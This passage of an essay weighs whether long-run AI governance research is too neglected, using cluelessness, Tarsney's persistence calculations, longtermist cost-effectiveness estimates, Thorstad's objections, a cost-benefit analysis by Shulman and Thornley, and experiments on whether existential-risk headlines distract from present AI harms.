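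A survey on a narrower subject found far more agreement. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society how far they agreed with 50 statements about what companies building AGI should do. In *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues reported that the 51 who replied overwhelmingly supported practices such as assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous capabilities and letting outsiders audit models. This is good evidence that the field shares some goals. But it is easier to agree that a company should test its models than on how a law requiring the tests would affect international competition. An expert could support all of these practices and still be unsure about both of Muehlhauser's examples.

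By April 2023, Muehlhauser was more willing to name goals. The piece that Lizka reposted lists 12 policies he tentatively favoured for the United States, including licences for developing the most powerful models, security features on advanced chips, incident reporting, and off switches for large computing clusters. He warned that any of them could do more harm than good, and that experts disagreed about each one. The economist Tyler Cowen objected that the chip features sounded like total surveillance of computers and would drive activity underground. He also asked why someone so worried about AI would propose so many regulations but not address the government subsidies that speed it up.

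By 2025, Berger and Oehlsen saw greater agreement about some of the worst risks. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had said that preventing an AI catastrophe should be a global priority comparable to avoiding nuclear war. But Berger and Oehlsen still reported "substantial uncertainty and expert disagreement" about how different policies would affect the risks and benefits. One group that their organisation had funded found that language models could help people with little laboratory training to develop new pathogens, while another found that existing models didn't substantially raise the risk of a biological attack. The two groups looked at somewhat different conditions, but a minister who read both findings would still have no clear idea of how urgent new rules are. In 2026 Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor were still arguing about whether AI's dangers justify extraordinary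 government action at all.

So people seem to agree more than they did in 2020 about what could go wrong, and somewhat more about what companies should do. They show little sign of agreeing on the larger questions of regulation and speed.

It would help to know whether they would agree more after hearing one another's reasons. A Policy Delphi study of the 53 goals could test this. In such a study, experts answer questions, see how the others answered, and then answer again. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) ran one in two rounds on the future of AI governance in Europe, with policymakers, researchers and campaign groups. If the answers on the 53 goals moved closer together, that would suggest the reader who called this work neglected was right, whereas continued disagreement would favor Muehlhauser's view.

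### Cluelessness

Philosophers call a more general version of this problem cluelessness. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, begins with the effects that every action has on the distant future. If you help an old lady across the road, you delay a few strangers by seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and even a short delay changes which child is conceived. Everything that child and their descendants do then follows partly from your good deed.

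These effects persist, and they don't cancel out. If each effect is equally likely to be one unit good or one unit bad, the total will typically be about 8 units from zero after 100 effects and about 80 after 10,000. The unforeseen effects will almost certainly outweigh the benefit to the old lady.

Greaves argues that these unforeseen effects shouldn't worry anyone. For every way that helping someone could lead to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible way that walking past could. These possibilities cancel out, so they don't change the *expected* value of helping, and you can decide based on the benefit you can foresee. Greaves calls this situation simple cluelessness.

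Complex cluelessness is much more troublesome. It arises when you have real reasons to think one option would have better long-run effects, different reasons to think the other would, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population for decades, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. This effect could be larger than the benefit to the children, and you can't assume it averages out to zero, because the arguments on each side aren't symmetrical.

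Muehlhauser's two examples fit this description closely. The arguments that regulation would help concern how developers behave, while the arguments that it would hurt concern competition between states. Having an argument on each side does not justify calling the result 50–50.

One way to represent this state of mind is with a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Take a grant with a 40% chance of doing 100 units of good, and suppose the evidence supports any chance of equal harm between 20% and 50%. The grant's expected value is then anywhere from +20 to −10. Greaves considers three rules for such cases:

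- An option is permissible unless every probability in the range favours some alternative. Both making the grant and refusing it would then be permissible.
- An option is permissible only if no probability in the range favours an alternative. Neither choice would then be permissible, though the funder has to make one of them.
- If the probabilities disagree, there is no fact about whether the choice is permissible.

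She tentatively finds the third rule the most promising explanation of why such decisions feel so uncomfortable. She allows that a sceptic may be right that a rational person simply settles on a number and acts on it. The choice of rule matters to a funder. Under the first rule, for example, a funder who refuses the grant needs a reason other than uncertainty about whether it would do good or harm.

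### Whether a difference can last

Even someone who knows a goal's sign might doubt that its benefits would last. Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, tests that doubt with a calculation. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. The alternative is research on pandemics from new pathogens, which would slightly improve humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years. He estimates the value of the research in three steps:

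1. He supposes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, its chance of surviving them would rise by one percentage point. A grant of $1 million buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by 2 in 100 trillion.
2. He multiplies this by what civilisation is worth per year. If people stay on Earth, he puts that at 6 billion years of healthy life, so the grant is worth 0.00012 healthy years for each year that its effect lasts.
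3. He allows for events that would wipe out the difference. Something else might destroy civilisation later anyway. Or, if humanity did die out, another intelligent species might take its place.

To beat public health, the effect would have to last about 10,000 ÷ 0.00012, or 83 million years on average. But if people start to settle other star systems a thousand years from now, it has to last only about 7,400 years, because the number of stars they could reach grows roughly with the cube of time. Tarsney considers that plausible but far from obvious.

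He chose most of these figures to be unfavourable to longtermism, and some of them greatly affect the result. If the grant raised the chance of survival by 1 in 10 billion, and civilisation in our solar system became a hundred times as valuable, an effect that lasted about 170 years would be enough, even if nobody ever left the solar system.

Tarsney then allows for uncertainty about the figures. Even if there is only a 1-in-1,000 chance that people settle the stars and, if they do, a 1-in-1,000 chance that the effect lasts a million years or more, the pandemic research is still worth at least 47 times as much as public health. Adding small chances of faster travel and of vast numbers of simulated minds raises this to at least 160 billion times as much.

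He therefore concludes that longtermism survives this challenge if people are willing to maximise expected value whatever the odds, but that on some reasonable views of the world, the case for it rests on tiny probabilities of astronomical benefits. Many people suspect that this kind of reasoning, which he calls fanaticism, is flawed.

Tarsney assumes that the grant would raise the chance of survival, and sets aside harmful side effects. That seems fair for much pandemic research, but not for AI governance. Suppose the grant has a 60% chance of raising the chance of survival and a 40% chance of lowering it by the same amount. Its expected effect is then a fifth as large. If people stay on Earth, the grant barely beats public health even if its effect lasts until the planet becomes uninhabitable. If they settle the stars, the reduction matters little, because the effect has to last about 11,000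 years instead of 7,400 to beat public health.

A large enough future can therefore make work worthwhile even if it is only slightly more likely to help than to harm. But work that is equally likely to help or harm has an expected value of zero, however large the future is. Someone who can say only that the chance of helping is between 45% and 55% is in an even worse position, because a larger future increases the possible harm as well as the possible benefit.

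Tarsney also expects the effects of reforming institutions or values to fade faster than those of preventing extinction. Later governments may undo a reform, or might have adopted it anyway. This weakens the long-run case for a good deal of AI governance work. The main exception is work on lock-in, because the merits or mistakes of a constitution that AI made nearly impossible to change could last for a very long time.

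### The same doubt about ordinary policy

Not knowing which long-run goals would help can make present-day problems more appealing to work on, because researchers can more easily tell whether their work is helping. For example, if a government required companies to test their hiring tools for bias, researchers could measure within two years whether the tools had become fairer.

But the law would have long-run effects too. It might create inspectors who later make transformative AI safer, but it might also give the state powers over software that a future ruler uses against opponents. Nobody knows how to weigh these possibilities, so anyone who counts them is also uncertain whether the hiring law would do more good than harm. Greaves says the same of a government's decision to go to war or to raise taxes to pay for schools, and of a private person's decision to have children or give up caffeine.

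Confidence in the hiring law is about its effects over the next few years. That confidence may be well founded, and it is a good reason to pass the law if those effects matter most. But it doesn't show that the law is more likely than a treaty on robot soldiers to improve the world of 2080.

One advantage of the hiring law is that people can see some of its results. If the tests made employers abandon the tools and go back to hiring their friends, officials could find out and amend the law. They won't be able to make that kind of correction for an effect that appears after transformative AI has arrived. Tarsney similarly argues that general doubts about whether anyone can change the world for the better count equally against near-term and long-run work, while doubts about whether a change will last count especially against long-run work.

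A funder can easily apply this doubt to only one of the options it is comparing. Suppose it turns down an AI governance grant at $50,000 per unit of benefit and buys bednets at $40,000 instead. The first figure accounts for possible long-run harm and the second doesn't, even though Greaves uses bednets as an example of complex cluelessness. If the funder left long-run harm out of both, the governance grant would cost $25,000 a unit and be the better choice. If it included the harm in both, it would have to estimate how the bednets would affect the population over the next century, and it might not know which to choose.

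Most people make everyday decisions under this kind of uncertainty without much trouble. Greaves thinks that someone who froze whenever the arguments were inconclusive would have something close to an illness. She leaves open whether people trying to do the most good are also wrong to hesitate, or whether her account has missed what makes their case different. A finance minister can't wait for philosophers to settle that, because the budget has a deadline and keeping the tax rate unchanged would also affect the next century.

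## Whether the barriers justify leaving the work to a few

A graduate choosing a thesis topic has a deadline too, and so does a funder with a year's budget to spend. Many effective altruists make such choices by rating each problem on its importance, its tractability and its neglectedness. With suitable definitions, the product of the three is the good that one more person would do:

- Importance is the good that comes from solving 1% of the problem.
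- Tractability is the percentage of the problem that people would solve for each 1% increase in the size of the field.
- Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more person increases the field.

The percentages cancel, leaving the good done per extra person. A barrier that keeps researchers away makes the field smaller, so each newcomer increases its size by a larger percentage. Under this formula, Muehlhauser's four reasons justify staying away only if they lower the problem's tractability or importance by more than they raise its neglectedness.

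### When a small field makes up for a hard problem

Suppose 5,000 people work on the algorithms that governments and companies use today, as Anna does, and 100 study the long-run outcomes of transformative AI, as Omar does. (The 100 is close to the narrow count, while the 5,000 is invented.) Suppose also that the two problems are equally important, but that Omar's is twenty times less tractable:

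| | Anna's field | Omar's field |
|---|---|---|
| People now | 5,000 | 100 |
| Growth from one more person | 0.02% | 1% |
| Share of the problem solved by doubling the field | 20% | 1% |
| Share solved by one more person | 0.004% | 0.01% |

One more person would solve 2.5 times as large a share of Omar's problem as of Anna's, because Omar's field is fifty times smaller. But if doubling Omar's field would solve only 0.1% of his problem, that person would do four times as much good in Anna's field.

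The calculation assumes that each doubling of a field solves about the same share of its problem, so early researchers achieve more than later ones. EA Forum's *ITN framework* notes that the method suits problems with such diminishing returns. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, in *The Significance Persistence Contingency Framework*, replace neglectedness with "leverage", which also covers problems where extra people become more useful as the field grows. Verifying an AI treaty may be such a problem. Designing the inspections takes a chip engineer, a lawyer and someone who has inspected weapons sites, so an engineer working without the other two may achieve nothing, however neglected the subject is.

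A field can also be small because able people tried it and gave up. Suppose you think a question is as likely to be solvable as hopeless, and that each serious attempt at a solvable question has a 10% chance of visible progress. After twenty failed attempts, the chance that the question is solvable drops from 50% to about 11%, whereas it stays at 50% if nobody has tried. The field might have five people either way, so you can't tell from its size whether others have tried and failed.

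This is why it matters which barrier kept people out. A finance ministry that budgets three years at a time won't commission a study of taxation without wages, whether the study would be easy or hard. The lack of such studies is therefore weak evidence that they would fail. Similarly, if Omar never starts a thesis because he expects journals to reject it, its absence is weak evidence that the research would have failed. Choosing intermediate goals is different, since Muehlhauser and others spent years trying to do it and agreed on very little. Someone deciding whether to join them should therefore consider the problem less tractable.

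A short planning horizon can also make a problem less tractable, because a study solves nothing if no ministry reads it. But it is circular to argue that a problem must be hopeless because nobody works on it, and that nobody should work on it because it is hopeless.

### What the distant future adds

How much long-run outcomes matter depends heavily on how much weight future generations get. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, give them the same weight as people today. They defend the view that in the biggest decisions we face now, such as how a society spends its money or which career a person chooses, the most important feature of an option is its impact on the far future, meaning everything from about a century on. They argue that every option close to the best overall in these decisions is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good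 then than it does sooner.

Greaves and MacAskill argue that effects can last when the world is about to settle into one of several lasting states, though they accept the natural objection that effects often fade. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) compares the world to a golf ball on a windy green, which rolls about until it drops into a hole and stays there. Extinction is one such lasting state. Another is a dictatorship whose AI police find every rebel, whose AI army can't stage a coup, and whose leader hands over power to an AI with the same goals.

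Greaves and MacAskill estimate the value of work on AI as follows:

1. They assume at least a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as human extinction within the century. The experts they cite tend to say 1–10%.
2. They estimate that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least 1% of those catastrophes. That lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points, so each $100 lowers it by one in a trillion.
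3. They multiply this by the number of future lives at stake. Their main estimate is a trillion trillion. Their most restricted estimate is 100 trillion, which assumes that people stay on Earth, last about a million years and never create digital minds.

For comparison, $100 spent on bednets saves about 0.025 lives in the near future. Here are the lives that $100 would save, on average, by their figures:

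| Spending | A trillion trillion future lives | A billion billion | 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |

Of the three, only AI beats bednets in every column, but it also has the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill say there are no hard data on how much AI safety work achieves, so the 1% in the second step is a judgement. If that figure were 4,000 times too high, the work would still match bednets, even in the last column.

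They add that research into which projects would help, such as Omar's, could itself do more good than bednets, as long as later governments or donors act on the findings.

Their argument depends on AI risk being neglected, as they acknowledge. When they wrote, Open Philanthropy was spending under $30 million a year on it, and by 2025 it was giving about $400 million. If the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion as total spending rises, it might now be a thirteenth of what it was. In the last column, $100 would then save about 8 lives instead of 100, still some 300 times as many as the same amount spent on bednets.

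### Thorstad's objections to the sums

The philosopher David Thorstad grants longtermists most of their moral assumptions but disputes their calculations. *High risk, low reward* begins with a simple model in which every century of civilisation has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. This equals the value of only four centuries if the risk is 20% per century, and of almost a thousand if it is 0.1%.

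If somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks unchanged, the value of the future becomes *v*(1 − (1 − *f*)*r*)/*r*, which is *fv* more than before. Even removing this century's risk entirely is worth only one extra century, because the people saved face the same danger in the next one. In this model, a high risk doesn't strengthen the longtermist case, although many longtermists think the risk is very high and believe that it does. If the cut is measured in percentage points, a higher risk makes each point less valuable.

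Longtermists' best reply is to suppose that the danger is temporary. If a risk of 20% per century lasts two centuries and then drops to 0.1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the danger lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century. Thorstad examines three reasons to expect the danger to be short: people may become wiser, richer societies may spend more on safety, and settlers on other planets may survive a disaster on Earth. He finds none convincing. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, for example, but an engineered disease or a hostile AI could follow them there.

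He leaves out the possibility that AI ends the danger, perhaps by putting civilisation under a single authority that can manage every other risk. He says, fairly, that the question is too large for one paper, but this possibility matters most here. If transformative AI leads to a regime that nobody can remove, the dangerous period might end within decades, and the character of that regime would matter for a very long time. Anyone who worries about lock-in already believes something like this could happen.

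Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, adds more specific corrections. One is that even a tiny increase in humanity's chance of surviving for a billion years would be a large achievement. A one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long requires an existential risk below two in a million per century, roughly 100,000 times lower than many longtermists think it is now.

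Another correction is to count the other dangers. A pandemic or a war may still end civilisation soon after someone prevents an AI catastrophe. At a total risk of 20% per century, Greaves and MacAskill's most restricted estimate falls from 100 trillion lives to about 40 billion. In a well-known model of biosecurity spending, this correction and a narrower focus on the present century together raise the cost of saving a year of life from $18–50 to $35,000–100,000.

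He also objects to assuming that the population will stay at 10 billion or grow. If fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, as some demographers expect, only about 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born.

These corrections greatly reduce the AI estimate. With 40 billion future lives at stake, $100 of AI work saves 0.04 lives, barely more than bednets do. With 30 billion, it saves 0.03, and with both corrections together it saves fewer still. But a total risk of 20% fits poorly with Greaves and MacAskill's deliberately low figure of 0.1% for AI. Most people who put the total that high think AI is a large part of it, and Ord puts the risk from AI at about 10%. If $1 billion would remove one hundredth of that risk, $100 would save about 4 lives, or 160 times as many as bednets.

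Thorstad's models also treat every catastrophe as extinction and leave out digital minds, so we can learn little from them about whether a surviving civilisation is free or how it treats the machines it creates. He suspects that a short future would reduce the value of improving those things too, and he is probably right. His work is a good reason to distrust any estimate in the trillions, but it doesn't show that a hundred researchers are enough.

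### The case from people alive today

Someone can reject all this reasoning about future generations and still want more people to do the work. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use the cost-benefit method that American agencies apply to road safety. They consider a ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, costing up to $400 billion, and assume that it cuts 0.1 percentage points from the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people.

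At least five in nine people would die in such a catastrophe, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average. The Department of Transportation's lowest figure for the value of a life is $7 million, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley discount this by 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package pays for itself even counting only them. Their actual estimate is that the package would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost.

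AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the package. By the same method, that spending would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Nobody can measure whether it would, but the required reduction is small.

Their method counts deaths, so it would miss a future in which everyone survives and a few people own everything. But people alive today would live in that future too. Someone who is 30 in 2026 will be 49 in 2045. Suppose that a badly designed settlement after transformative AI would cost each of a country's 60 million people $5,000 a year for thirty years, or $9 trillion in all. A $1 million study of how to avoid it would be worth the money if it reduced the chance of that settlement by 1 in 9 million. With stakes that large, whether the study would help at all, or would do harm, matters far more than its cost.

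This argument supports work on taxes, armies and political power much better than work on who owns distant planets. It also has a political advantage. Shulman and Thornley warn that a government that took strong longtermism literally might have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, and the public would vote it out. They propose a smaller role for longtermism, such as persuading people to pay for refuges from which survivors of a catastrophe could rebuild.

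### Whether present-day policy work does the job anyway

Perhaps the long run doesn't need its own researchers, because people who work on today's problems improve it without trying. Muehlhauser's list of helpful work in Open Philanthropy's post gives this idea some support. He mostly doesn't explain how each item would affect transformative AI, but it is easy to suggest a route for some of them:

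- Several reports examined how engineers can gain justified confidence that a deep learning system will behave as intended. If armies adopt strict tests for today's target-recognition software, they may refuse to field robot soldiers that can't pass them.
- Analysts collected data on who makes advanced chips and the machines that produce them. Governments could use the same data to work out which factories and shipments a treaty on powerful AI would have to monitor.
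- The Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, ran seminars on AI for congressional staff. Some of the people who attended may be advising senators when the important decisions arrive.

Work like this is hard to classify as near-term or long-term. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that the two labels mix up four separate matters: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Each is a matter of degree. Some invented examples show how they come apart:

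| Question | AI | Effects | Certainty | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this hiring tool rank some names lower? | Today's | Now | High | Limited |
| Could such tools fix inequality in place for generations? | Today's | Decades | Low | Large |
| Could next year's model shut down a power grid? | More advanced | Within a year | Medium | Large |
| Whom should robot soldiers obey? | Much more advanced | Lasting | Low | Extreme |

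Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that people overlook questions like the one in the second row because they belong to neither camp. They also think the labels cause pointless arguments. For example, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni once objected to Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey to show that experts didn't expect superhuman AI soon. But Bostrom's argument didn't require it to come soon. The two disagreed about whether anyone could do useful work on the problem yet, which the survey couldn't settle.

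In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argue that people who care about the long run should follow present-day work, because the policies and partnerships that form now could significantly affect later outcomes. People who work on immediate problems can in turn use the other group's forecasting and contingency planning. Omar might learn from Anna's audits how inspectors gain access to a system that its owner wants to hide, and he might warn her that a law written for software that gives advice will fail once the software acts by itself.

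Present-day work may even do most of the long-run good. Suppose that a year of Anna's work does a tenth as much for long-run outcomes as a year of Omar's. Her 5,000 colleagues would still do five times as much for the long run as his 100. Even so, a new graduate would do ten times as much for the long run by joining Omar's field. The work that helps people most now is also unlikely to be the work that helps people most in a century.

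Loi and colleagues hope that accountability work today will build institutions that can handle whatever the future brings. That could help, but such institutions usually depend on companies fearing fines, governments needing taxpayers, and voters being able to remove their leaders. Transformative AI could undermine each of these conditions, and auditing a hiring tool gives nobody a reason to study what would replace them.

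A rough test is whether a question would still need an answer if AI never improved beyond today's models. If not, people who work on current systems are unlikely to answer it. Several of the questions in this field fail that test:

- How should people share income once employers no longer need most of them?
- Should a digital mind be able to own property, vote or refuse to be copied?
- What would make a country keep its promise to share power after it had won the race to superintelligence?
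- How long should a constitution bind people if AI can enforce it perfectly?

Research on retraining, for instance, helps workers move from one job to another, but it is of little use to a country with hardly any jobs to move to.

### Whether long-run work distracts from present harms

Some critics think the greater danger is that long-run work already gets too much attention. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* disputes, urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. Loi and colleagues describe one way this attention could reach lawmakers. In 2022, a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed someone in Senator Martin Heinrich's office, and Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. This is good evidence of access, but showing that it distracted the senators would also require evidence that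 they spent less time on present harms as a result.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the effect on the public. The experiments ran in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Some participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in a single newspaper style so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

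The headlines about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing such a threat, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms:

| Effect of existential-risk headlines on ratings of immediate harms | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (out of 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
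| Their likelihood (out of 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they occurred (out of 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 looks like distraction. It narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and the third and largest study didn't reproduce it. Of the other figures in the table, only the rise of 0.18 was significant after that correction. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

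This is fairly strong evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses. It is much weaker evidence about years of such headlines, because participants answered straight after reading them. It also can't show what happens to funding or researchers' time, which are limited, whereas people can become more worried about everything at once. Testing that would mean following grants and careers, for example by checking whether foundations that began to fund work on existential risk cut their grants for work on discrimination. Hoes and Gilardi draw a suitably modest conclusion. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't automatically come at the expense of present ones.

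Present harms may attract more attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found evidence that public concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They say warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement.

Long-run research could also divert only a small amount of money. If each of the 106 people in the narrow count costs $200,000 a year, the total is about $21 million, or roughly 5% of what Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in 2025. The complaint about resources applies far more to technical alignment research, and the complaint about attention applies far more to chief executives who predict superintelligence. Officials' time is scarcer, though, and a minister's adviser who can take on only one more topic has to leave others out.

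### How much neglect each view would accept

The formula for importance, tractability and neglectedness can also suggest how large a field should be. People should keep moving from Anna's field to Omar's until one more person would do equal good in either. If each doubling of a field solves the same share of its problem, that happens when the number of people in each field is proportional to its importance multiplied by its tractability. Here is how the 5,100 people in the earlier example would divide, if doubling Anna's field still solves 20% of her problem:

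| Importance of Omar's problem compared with Anna's | Share solved by doubling Omar's field | People in Omar's field | Share of all 5,100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Equal | 0.1% | 25 | 0.5% |
| Equal | 1% | 243 | 5% |
| 10 times | 1% | 1,700 | 33% |
| 100 times | 1% | 4,250 | 83% |
| 4,000 times | 1% | 5,075 | 99.5% |

Someone who is sure that nothing useful can be done yet belongs in the top row and would accept complete neglect. Loi and colleagues would probably accept near-complete neglect of research on superintelligence, though they want institutions that can cope with the future.

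Thorstad's corrections rule out the bottom rows for anyone who expects the danger to last for many centuries. They leave the middle rows open, because he accepts that reducing existential risk might still be quite valuable. Shulman and Thornley would expand the work as long as the benefits to citizens exceed the costs. Their $10 billion over ten years for AI safety and governance is nearly twice what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2025, but they don't say how much of it should go to long-run questions. Prunkl and Whittlestone don't propose a share either, and would rather see researchers spread out across the gaps between the two camps.

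Greaves and MacAskill's arithmetic leads towards the bottom row, but they aren't sure that strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best long-run projects. Spending on AI governance is so far below that level that their doubt makes no practical difference to it.

In the example, when the two problems are equally important, the present split of 50 to 1 is right only if doubling Omar's field would solve 0.4% of his problem. Someone who thinks Omar's problem is ten times as important as Anna's would have to put that figure at 0.04% to consider a hundred people the right number.
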